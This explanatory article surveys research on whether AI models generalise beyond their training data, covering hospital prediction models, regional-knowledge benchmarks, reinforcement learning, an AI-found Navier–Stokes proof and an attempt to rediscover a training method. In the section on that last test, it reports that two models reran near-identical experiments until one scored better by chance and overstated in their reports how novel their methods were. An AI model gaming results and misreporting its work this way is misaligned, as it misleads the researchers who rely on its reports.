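A hospital's local context is harder to look up than a state's law. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2024) studied four hospitals in one New York health system. The study's model, ClinicLLM, is a 109-million-parameter version of BERT trained on about 4.1 billion words of clinical notes from all four hospitals. It predicts from a doctor's admission note whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

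The researchers measured its performance with AUC. If $s(x)$ is the model's risk score for patient $x$, then

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big)$$

where $x^+$ is a randomly chosen patient who returned and $x^-$ is one who did not, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% is no better than tossing a coin.

They first fine-tuned one model on labelled notes from all four hospitals, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each hospital on its own notes. The test patients were new and arrived in the second half of 2021, after the period the training notes covered.

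| Hospital | Its own training notes | AUC, one model for all | AUC, tuned locally | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.60% | 73.95% | −0.87% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.04% | 73.22% | +0.25% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.90% | 71.57% | +2.39% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.20% | 57.21% | +11.74% |

The shared model was useful at the two large hospitals but almost useless at Hospital 4. Local fine-tuning helped most at Hospital 4, but the 11.74% relative improvement was a gain of only six percentage points from a very low starting point. Few hospitals would want to use the resulting model.

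Unfamiliar wording does not explain the failure. On the later notes, ClinicLLM's median perplexity was 3.01 at Hospital 4 and between 2.97 and 3.07 at the others. It could predict the words in Hospital 4's notes as well as those in the other hospitals' notes, but not which patients would return. In the terms of the first section, this looks less like a change in $p(x)$ than in $p(y\mid x)$, where similar notes lead to different outcomes. For example, hospitals might discharge patients at different stages of recovery or have different arrangements for care at home.

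Training on more notes from elsewhere did not help either. When Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 107,000 notes chosen for their similarity to Hospital 4's, its AUC there was 49.98%, worse than after fine-tuning on the hospital's own 3,451 notes.

The collapse at Hospital 4 may be a problem of time as much as place. The shared model scored 70.9% there on notes from the same period as the training data, and its score collapsed only on notes from later patients. Something about the hospital or its patients may have changed in 2021.

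Hospital 4's test sample was probably small as well. If the hospital supplied the same share of the later test notes as of the training notes, its score comes from roughly 440 notes and 60 readmissions, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 20 points, but it could explain much of the six-point gain from local fine-tuning.

The mix of patients also affects the score. Across all four hospitals, AUC was 81% for patients aged 18 to 35 and 65% for those over 60. The model would therefore score lower at a hospital with many elderly patients, even if that hospital had no unusual local practices. Patient numbers and training data don't explain everything, because the model still did better at Hospital 1 when the researchers used equal numbers of fine-tuning notes from Hospitals 1 and 2.

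### A model trained on one health system's records

In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, an overlapping team (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) then asked whether a larger model trained on hospital records could beat the best general-purpose ones. They trained their model, Lang1, from scratch in three sizes, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The data comprised 80 billion tokens of notes from NYU Langone, a New York health system, and 627 billion tokens of web text, and training drew equally on the two.

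Their test, ReMedE, has five tasks based on real patients from 2024. Four are to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, whether one who leaves will be readmitted within 30 days, how long the stay will last, and whether the insurer will at first refuse to pay. The fifth is to work out a standard score for the burden of chronic illness from the notes alone.

Without fine-tuning, even very large generalist models, including GPT-4o and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, did poorly on most of the five tasks. The best AUC for predicting death was 94.2%, but scores on the other four tasks ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%.

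Lang1 did no better at this stage. As it was pretrained on millions of notes, it improved at answering questions about a passage, but its scores on the hospital tasks stayed near chance. To predict what happened to patients, it needed fine-tuning on notes labelled with the outcome, as shown by the comparison with Llama 3.2, a generalist model of the same size. The figures are AUC, and each fine-tuned score comes from a model trained only on that task.

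| Task | Lang1, before | Llama 3.2, before | Lang1, after | Llama 3.2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48% | 56% | 77% | 72% |
| Death in hospital | 56% | 62% | 96% | 95% |
| Length of stay | 55% | 49% | 77% | 73% |
| Chronic illness | 54% | 52% | 90% | 88% |
| Refusal by insurer | 43% | 38% | 87% | 85% |

After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat the best model without fine-tuning on every task, by margins ranging from 1.66 points for predicting death to 23.66 points for predicting refusal by the insurer. Llama 3.2 improved almost as much when fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, so most of Lang1's advantage came from those examples.

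Jiang and colleagues report that Lang1 beat fine-tuned generalist models by 3.64 to 6.75 points. That is hard to reconcile with the table, which also comes from their results and shows gaps of only one or two points on three of the tasks. One of those generalists had 70 billion parameters, but memory limits restricted the researchers to a lighter fine-tuning method for it that leaves most of the weights unchanged. Training on hospital notes helped most when labelled examples were scarce.

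### Testing Lang1 in Boston

Lang1's lead could come from learned patterns in how doctors write about patients, which should be useful in any hospital, or from patterns specific to NYU Langone. To find out, the researchers tested it on readmissions at Beth Israel, a Boston hospital, using the public research dataset MIMIC-III.

| Fine-tuned on | Lang1 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.6% | 45.5% |
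| NYU Langone notes | 66.4% | 60.8% |
| Boston notes | 67.7% | 58.3% |

With fine-tuning on NYU notes, Lang1 led Llama 3.2 by 5.6 points in Boston and 5 points in New York. Because the leads are similar, most of Lang1's advantage on this task appears to come from clinical rather than local knowledge.

Lang1's score still fell from 77% in New York to 66.4% in Boston. The fairest comparison is with a model trained in the new place, as Calderon, Porat and colleagues argued for domain shifts in general. Fine-tuning Lang1 on Boston notes raised its score there by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. By that measure, the score fell almost entirely because Boston's patients or records were harder to predict.

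That may understate the local part, because the Boston training set had about 37,000 notes and New York's had about 362,000. A Boston model trained on as many notes might have done better. For Llama 3.2, the New York set was more useful than the Boston one, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the New York set to the size of Boston's.

This result is more encouraging than the one from Hospital 4, but it covers only one outside hospital. The Boston tests also included deaths and length of stay, with similar results, but not refusals by insurers. Refusals probably depend most on local arrangements, such as which companies insure a hospital's patients and what paperwork they demand. Lang1 also had its largest lead over models without fine-tuning on this task, and that lead has not been tested elsewhere.

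### Whether these predictions are a fair test of a chatbot

The comparison is fair for a hospital considering an off-the-shelf chatbot to predict readmissions, but it is a poor measure of the chatbot's medical knowledge. This is because Lang1 was trained on up to 362,259 discharge notes labelled with whether the patient came back, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 had no such examples. A doctor new to the hospital would also lack those examples, but would have years of experience seeing what happens to patients.

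The scoring method may also have lowered GPT-4o's performance. The researchers couldn't see the probabilities it gave to each option, so they asked it ten times and counted its choices. For a yes-or-no question, that allows only eleven levels of risk and leaves many patients tied. Such a count also isn't a real probability. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) makes this point about models that generate possible futures for a patient. If 60 of 100 simulated futures include a readmission, the patient's true risk is not necessarily 60%.

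AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so a model that doubled every patient's risk would get the same score. A chatbot's lack of information about how common each outcome is at NYU Langone therefore doesn't explain a low AUC. A low AUC means that the model failed to identify which details in the notes separated higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

Accuracy-based tests penalise a model for misjudging how common an outcome is. *ReMedi* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked directly whether patients would die, predicted death for 99.6% of those who died and 99.2% of those who survived. Its accuracy was 49.3%, but this doesn't show that it couldn't distinguish sicker patients from healthier ones. When it was prompted to reason first, its accuracy rose to 68.0% on deaths but fell from 62.8% to 50.3% on readmissions, so the prompt can change the result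 substantially. All of these chatbots are also older than the current ones.

The hospital tasks also depend on a different kind of local context from the legal ones. New York's deposit deadline is written in a public statute, so anyone can paste it into a prompt. But no document at NYU Langone lists which details in a note predict that an insurer will deny a claim. A model has to learn that pattern from thousands of past cases.

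## Knowledge held by regions and language communities

Most regional knowledge is public, unlike a hospital's records, but it may appear only in the local language or on a few local websites, so a model's training text can lack it too. Rules such as deposit deadlines, by contrast, vary from place to place but may be well documented in each one.

### Four kinds of question

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) sorts exam questions into four types. The examples below are illustrations about Ghana, not questions from the test.

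| Type | The answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | Is the same everywhere | What is the square root of 144? |
| Region-conditional | Changes from one region to another | How old must a person be to vote? |
| Region-anchored | Is a widely documented fact about one region | In what year did Ghana become independent? |
| Region-embedded | Is a fact about one region, recorded mainly in that community's own sources | Which drum leads the dancing at a particular town's festival? |

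The test has over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, from 86 countries. They come from school and university exams, professional qualifications and licence tests, such as those for drivers. About 78% are new, and the rest come from existing public tests. Native speakers checked the questions against the original exam papers. GPT-5.5 then translated every question into English so the researchers could ask it in both languages. The prompt always named the country.

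The table shows the percentage of questions that four leading commercial models answered correctly in the original language, with every language counting equally.

| Model | Agnostic | Conditional | Anchored | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 77.7 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
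| Average | 77.2 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 69.3 |

On average, these models scored 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. Open models scored lower on the region-anchored questions and dropped by almost the same amount, 14.4 points, on the region-embedded ones.

Guessing hides part of the gap. Suppose that a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among the four options for the rest. Its accuracy is then

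$$a=k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

An accuracy of 83.8% means that it knows about 78% of the answers, and 69.3% means about 59%, so the gap in knowledge would be 19 points. (Real models can also rule out some options, so this is only a rough correction.)

The models did better on region-anchored questions than on region-agnostic ones, which include mathematics and physics, presumably because famous events and people appear on so many pages. They scored 7.9 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-agnostic ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of locality, since each type contains different questions and some would be harder than others in any region.

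### Why local rules cost the models so little

The models scored only 3.6 points lower on average on region-conditional questions than on region-agnostic ones. GPT-5.4-mini dropped 7.3 points, and the other three dropped between 1.1 and 3.4.

This result is evidence against the strong form of the claim, that models struggle whenever the right answer depends on a place. It fits the weak form, because answers that vary by country need not cause trouble if the training text covers each country well. A country's voting age and speed limits, for example, are local facts, but they also appear in government guides, news reports and encyclopedias.

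The test also makes such questions easier than they are in ordinary use. The prompt names the country, so the model doesn't have to infer which country's rules apply. It only has to choose the right answer from four options, whereas the models that did badly on Sydney's tenancy law in the three-city study had to cite the exact provision. National exams may also include few questions about any one state's law.

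Besides rules, the region-conditional questions cover historical interpretations and religious or political positions on which school curricula differ. Romanou and colleagues warn that scoring a model against one official answer rewards that view, so a high score in this category partly measures familiarity with the answers each country's examiners expect.

### Categories chosen by a model

GPT-5.5, one of the models in the table, classified each question by type. To check these labels, two AI researchers independently labelled 100 of the questions, reading them in English translation. The two agreed on 76, and GPT-5.5 agreed with each of them on about 80 on average. On the 76 where the researchers agreed, GPT-5.5 gave the same label about nine times in ten.

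Random labeling mistakes would tend to shrink the gaps between types by mixing easy questions with hard ones, but systematic mistakes could widen them. GPT-5.5 separated region-anchored from region-embedded questions by judging whether English-language reference works reliably covered a fact, and nobody checked these judgments against a count of sources. If it tended to label facts "local" because they were obscure to it, the region-embedded category would contain disproportionately many questions that are hard for models.

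GPT-5.5's own drop was 13.6 points, slightly smaller than the average, which is mildly reassuring. It isn't conclusive, because models from different companies tend to miss the same facts, as Aijaz and colleagues found for Arabic Wikipedia. Counting the pages that mention each fact would be a better test.

### Weak language skills or missing knowledge

If a model does badly on questions about Nepali festivals asked in Nepali, it may lack the relevant facts, or it may process Nepali poorly. Comparing its scores in Nepali and English doesn't separate these explanations, because the model probably processes English better but may have learned about the festivals from Nepali text.

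*The Masked Advantage* addresses this with a difference-in-differences design. Each model answers general questions, which need no local knowledge, and questions about local culture, both in English and in the local language. The gap between its English and local-language scores on the general questions measures how much weaker the model is in the local language. Subtracting that gap from the gap on the cultural questions estimates how much the local language helps the model access local knowledge.

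The cultural questions may also be harder than the general ones, which would make a drop of ten percentage points mean different things for each. The study therefore estimates the difficulty $b$ of every question and the ability $\theta$ of each model, separately for each language and type of question, using

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

and compares abilities instead of percentages.

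For Telugu and Nepali, the models' average ability was 1.22 lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 0.27 lower on cultural ones. Take a question that a model gets right 60% of the time in English. If it is a general question, a drop of 1.22 brings its chance of success in the local language down to 31%. If it is a cultural question, a drop of 0.27 brings it down to 53%. Had the model's weaker Telugu done as much harm on the cultural question as on the general one, it would also have fallen to 31%. The local-language advantage is the difference between the two drops:

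$$-0.27-(-1.22)=+0.95$$

The same calculation gives a positive result for all four groups of languages in the study, which run from those with the fewest digital resources to those with the most. (Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

| Languages | Gap on general questions | Gap on cultural questions | Local-language advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
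| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

The advantage appeared in 98% of model-language combinations. For most languages, it was too small to make up for the models' weaker command of the language, so a typical model would still answer a Telugu speaker's question about local culture more accurately in English. Leading commercial models have less of a handicap in languages other than English, and they usually did better on cultural questions in the local language even without a correction for that handicap.

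A model's country of origin also seems to matter. In Chinese, the advantage averaged 1.44 for six models built in China and 0.74 for the others. The difference could be because the models built in China were trained on more Chinese text, though the study did not examine their training data.

### A possible bias from translation

The design could exaggerate the advantage. Translators put the general questions from English into the local languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. Any loss of quality in translation therefore lowers scores in the local language on general questions and in English on cultural ones, and both effects increase the estimated advantage. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce the problem, but even a good translation may be less familiar to a model than the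 original wording.

The results of Romanou and colleagues are a useful check because all their questions were written in other languages and then translated into English. The table shows how many points higher each model scored in the original language than in English.

| Model | Agnostic | Anchored | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +4.7 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +3.6 | +9.1 |
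| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | −10.1 | −7.6 | −0.3 |

For the four commercial models, using the original language helped about as much with widely documented regional facts as with region-agnostic questions, but five to eight points more with locally recorded facts. Weak language skills can hide this advantage. The older Llama model did 10 points worse in the original language on region-agnostic questions, but almost equally well in both languages on region-embedded ones.

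So the local-language advantage probably doesn't come only from the direction of translation. Translation may still explain part of it, since region-embedded questions are full of names of dishes, instruments and customs that are hard to translate, and nobody fully checked GPT-5.5's translations.

One of the researchers' own calculations points slightly the other way. They measured how often a model got a question wrong in the original language when it had got the same question right in English. For 16 of the 20 open models, this happened more often with regional questions than with region-agnostic ones, by up to 5.8 percentage points. Lucky guesses could explain the difference, because models probably guess more on regional questions and a lucky guess in English is unlikely to be repeated in another language.

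### Languages and countries that models know least

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). Languages spoken mainly in poorer countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers, have a much smaller share than their number of speakers would suggest.

Models can do well in languages that make up a small share of the web. The best model in the tests by Romanou and colleagues scored 92.2% on questions in Gujarati and 90.5% on those in Nepali, not far below the 94.8% for Turkish. But in Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Ethiopia, the best score was 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. That score came from a version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion parameters, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 23.3%. Since such a small model beat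 the leading ones, all of them were probably guessing.

The exams differ in subject and difficulty, so these scores can't be used to rank how well the models know each language. For example, the best score in Galician was 31.7%, although Galician is close to Portuguese, which models handle well. Unusually hard questions or faults in the test seem more likely to explain this than an inability to read Galician.

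The researchers call a region-anchored or region-embedded question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either English or the original language. Overall, 13.6% of these questions were knowledge-dark, but the share was 34% for Ghana, 30% for Nigeria and 25% for Ethiopia, each with at least 2,000 questions. This is the best evidence in the study that models lack some regional knowledge altogether, because switching languages did not help.

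Models scored significantly below chance on about half of the knowledge-dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria. Ignorance alone would not produce such scores, so the models must have tended to prefer wrong options. They may have shared a misconception or picked an answer that is right in a better-documented place, but a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

Increasing model size alone may not close the performance gap between English and other languages. Larger open models did better on region-agnostic questions, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that this gap shrank with size. Their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a substantial narrowing.

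### Differences within one language

The benefit of asking questions in a local language varies between regions that share that language. Averaged over 22 models, asking regional questions in Chinese instead of English raised accuracy by 3.6 points for mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points for Hong Kong. This may be partly because Hong Kong's government publishes much of its material in both languages. Switching from English to Spanish raised accuracy by 2.3 points for Costa Rica, compared with an average of 0.2 points across Spanish-speaking countries.

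Gaps also exist within one rich country. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos et al., 2026) tested models on 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French about the 13 regions of metropolitan France, which excludes overseas regions such as Martinique. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from French documents on subjects ranging from local industry to folklore. Volunteers checked a quarter of them, Claude Opus 5 screened the rest, and volunteers then reviewed the questions that almost every model got wrong.

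The regional comparison covers 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On average, they answered about 64% of the questions correctly for Île-de-France, the region around Paris, and 52% for neighbouring Centre-Val de Loire. The regions ranked in a similar order for French, European and other multilingual models. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues attribute this to uneven coverage in the training text.

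They did not measure that coverage, however, and Corsica doesn't fit the explanation well. It has the fewest people of the 13 regions but came second, with about 60%. Wrong options may be easier to rule out for Corsica because it is an island with its own language and a famous history. The mix of subjects also varies by region. Population statistics, one of the models' worst subjects, make up 15% of the questions about Centre-Val de Loire and 5% of those about Île-de-France.

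Accuracy varied much more between models than between regions. Among the 32 open models, it rose by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much stronger commercial model, answered about 95% of the questions correctly, leaving little room for regional gaps. It may have scored higher because a related model wrote the questions, but two GLM-5.3 models from another company also scored 85–87%. So the 12-point gap applies to models small enough to run on a company's own computers, and a leading chatbot may answer questions about both regions well.

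### Regional French

CARTE-LV, a subset of 220 questions, covers words, expressions and habits of speech in different parts of France. General multilingual and European models scored slightly higher on these questions than on the full test. Models specialised in French had no consistent advantage over other models of the same size. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues suggest that regional French may be as scarce in collections of French text as in multilingual ones. This is plausible, because much of the French on the web is standard.

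The results for individual regions are too rough to show which dialects models know best. Luciole-23B, a French model with the highest overall score among the 32, got all 18 questions about Corsica right but only 8 of 17 about Centre-Val de Loire. With so few questions per region, a few difficult expressions could account for much of the difference.

CARTE-LV also tests knowledge about dialects, which is easier to measure than the ability to converse in one. A model might know that people in Lyon use a certain word and still misunderstand a message written the way people speak there. To measure conversational ability, researchers would need to ask a model the same question in standard French and in a regional variety, and compare the answers.

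### North American texts that models handled worse

Better documentation of a place does not always lead to better results. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) found that several models did poorly on texts about North America. They had seven models mark features such as dancing, fasting or the purpose of the ceremony in 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Anthropologists had written the descriptions, and experts had already marked the same features.

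All the models did badly, and the best F1 score was 0.41 out of 1. Longer texts and questions that required interpretation were especially hard. Four models (GPT-OSS, GPT-5 Nano, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V3.1) scored significantly lower on North American texts than on texts from at least one other region, such as Africa.

The effect was small, and only 47 of the texts were North American. After accounting for text length and several other factors, Goodall and colleagues found a shortfall of 0.030 in their main analysis, which was not statistically significant, and a statistically significant shortfall of 0.036 in a supplementary analysis. They could not identify a cause. "North American" refers to where the ritual took place, and anthropologists have traditionally studied societies very different from the Western mainstream. The amount of text about American life in general is therefore a poor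 guide to how well a model knows a particular community's ceremonies.

The task also required less regional knowledge than an exam does, because six of the seven models were given the description. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, searches the web and received only the names of the ritual and the culture and the details of the original publication. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from most other regions. This result is tentative because there were only 23 European texts, but the amount written about a place plausibly matters more when a model has to find the facts itself.

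## Whether models can do well outside their training data

The strong form of the claim, that models perform well only on tasks resembling their training data, rests on three premises:

1. All of a model's abilities come from imitating its training text.
2. An unfamiliar context calls for something that this text lacks.
3. Nothing else supplies what is missing.

None of the three claims holds in general, although models would have to fail in unfamiliar contexts if all three were true. Together, the claims still describe fairly well what happens when someone asks a chatbot about a local rule that it never learned and can't look up.

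### Learning from a checker instead of a document

Pretraining is a kind of imitation, since it rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure for tasks that a program can check. The model writes several answers to a question, the program scores each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

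Suppose the question is the sum of the first 100 odd numbers, which is 10,000, and two of eight attempts get it right. Under a common rule, which Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, also use, each attempt gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar r$ is the average score of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software then adjusts the probabilities of all the tokens in each attempt accordingly, including those in the reasoning before the answer.

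Some models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, learn from text they have just written rather than from solutions worked out by people, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. No existing document contains that text, so the premise that models only imitate documents is false for any model trained this way.

Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model with this reinforcement learning method and no human-written examples of reasoning. The model began to check its own work and to try several approaches to the same problem. People do both in ordinary web text, so the model probably learned the basics in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to use these habits where they led to right answers.

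Researchers disagree about how much new ability such training creates. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 open models of up to 32 billion parameters with the versions they had started from. It counted a solved problem as new if the starting model had finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. After allowing for problems that only the starting model solved, new problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics questions. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more consistently. However, the starting models had already learned to write out long reasoning, largely from stronger models' examples, which left less for further training to add.

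*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model could not solve became solvable during reinforcement learning. A model can learn to solve new problems even if the total number it solves stays flat or falls, because it may also lose others it used to solve occasionally. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

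The clearest example of new behaviour comes from puzzles in an invented programming language. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. One kind of puzzle asks for a factory that accepts any tape containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The game's original solutions existed only as images on old websites, and the researchers made up the new syntax and puzzles.

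A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because when every attempt scores 0, no attempt is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. The researchers began by giving partial credit for each test case that a factory handled correctly. After they switched back to all-or-nothing scoring, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 training steps, then improved abruptly. It eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

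Defending the imitation premise by counting the 742 practice puzzles as training data means that "training data" includes whatever a model discovers by trial and error, so its abilities are no longer limited to what people have written. The result does have limits, because the test puzzles were of the same kind as the practice ones, and in related experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models still did badly when a problem needed a completely different strategy.

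### Answers that were in no document

The premise that unfamiliar contexts require something missing from the training text is ambiguous, because the missing thing could be either the answer or the knowledge needed to work it out. The difference matters in mathematics, for example, where a model's training text can contain all the relevant definitions and techniques but not a given proof.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speeds in a finite time while the fluid's energy stays finite. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to settle whether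 this was possible.

A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The proof is therefore new and correct, whatever text the agents had learned from.

The agents did have help. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove the claim and others to disprove it, and passed useful ideas between the groups. The staff also gave the agents a solution to a related problem about frictionless fluids, which about 100 other agents had just found.

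Human mathematicians had done some of the groundwork too. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, building on an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had used Anthropic's models in August to prove a result about frictionless fluids. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Even if some of their ideas reached the model that way, it still had to find the proof for fluids with friction.

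*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often models can do this. It collected 50 unpublished physics research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. It tested five AI systems on the problems, once with web search and once without, and marked only the final answers.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
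|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

The researchers first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but on checking they found the errors in the experts' own solutions.

These results count against the strong form but support the weak one. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, which applies known techniques to a new case. Many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers, and the models often managed without looking the formulas up, so they had probably memorised much of the literature. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that an answer leaked into a model's training data. Such leaks are unlikely to have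 affected most of the 49 problems.

The weaker models' mistakes resemble models' errors about local rules. One problem was a four-dimensional version of a calculation published in five dimensions. Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas unchanged, much as a chatbot might apply California's 21-day deadline in New York. In another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting values from a paper it had found online instead of the ones in the question, a mistake it didn't make without web search. However, a physicist can work out the four-dimensional formula from the five-dimensional one, which isn't possible with the two states' deadlines.

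### A training method that two models failed to invent

The best recent evidence on the other side comes from AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group, in which models had to invent a new way of training language models. The target was the improvement achieved by SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on AI chips for experiments and no internet access.

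GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from existing methods it knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated in their reports how new their methods were.

Much of the difficulty lay in making SDPO work, and unfamiliarity with the method was not the main obstacle. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 showed signs of having memorised the paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the text of the paper.

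The test is also harder than it sounds, because SDPO is a published success and most ideas that human researchers try never become papers. A human team with the same budget might well have failed to match SDPO. The models had only one method to rediscover, so the test can't show how often they would fail at this kind of work.

The contrast with Navier–Stokes may have more to do with feedback than with novelty. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, whereas a training method can look better or worse from one run to the next. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly reports that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify but do poorly on more open-ended research.

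### What can be derived and what must be told

These cases suggest that it is more useful to distinguish answers by whether they follow from information the model already has than by whether the context is familiar. An answer that does follow may still be extremely difficult to find. But when an answer depends on a fact that could easily have been different, someone or something has to supply that fact to the model.

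Information theory makes this exact. Let $K$ be everything the model has to go on, from its training and its prompt. Let $Y$ be the right answer and $Z$ the answer that the model reaches by reasoning from $K$ alone. Then

$$I(Y;Z)\le I(Y;K)$$

where $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This result, the data processing inequality, means that reasoning can bring out information that is already in $K$ but can't add any.

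For the Navier–Stokes problem, $K$ contained the equations and the rules of mathematics, which determined the answer. Finding it still cost "millions of dollars" by OpenAI executives' estimate, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

A model can't deduce New York's deadline for returning a security deposit from other facts, because the state's legislators could have chosen another number. Suppose a model knows everything about New York except this deadline, and knows that among states with similar laws, 40% allow 30 days, 35% allow 21 and 25% allow 14. (These shares are invented.) Its best guess is 30 days, with a 40% chance of being right, and more reasoning won't improve those odds. The guess is wrong, since New York allows 14 days.

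A clinic's drug stock is an even clearer case. Whether the clinic has a particular antibiotic this afternoon depends on this week's deliveries and prescriptions, so even a model that knew all of medicine would need to see the stock list.

Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that a checkable reward requires a checkable task. Lean can check a new proof because it only needs the rules of logic. A program that checks answers about New York's deadline needs the deadline itself. Training against that program would teach the model the right number, but only because somebody had already entered it.

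Most practical questions depend partly on facts that a model can't work out by reasoning. Once a model has New York's 14-day rule for returning security deposits, it can tell a tenant who moved out on 3 March that the landlord has until 17 March, and consider whether an exception applies. Better reasoning therefore makes a model more useful for local questions, provided that it has the relevant rule.

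Even in physics, some problems depend on information that someone must supply. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their tests that two of the problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, such as how to define a quantity. A model could not infer the intended convention from physics alone, so the researchers accepted answers under any of the conventions that the models had chosen.

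### Guessing an unwritten custom

The distinction is less clear when related facts narrow down the answer without settling it. For example, a visitor might ask a model whether to bring food or flowers to a funeral in a village whose custom nobody has ever written down. The model has read about ten neighbouring villages, and in nine of them guests bring food.

If the eleventh village is a typical member of the group, a simple estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance that guests bring food there at

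$$\frac{9+1}{10+2}\approx 83\%$$

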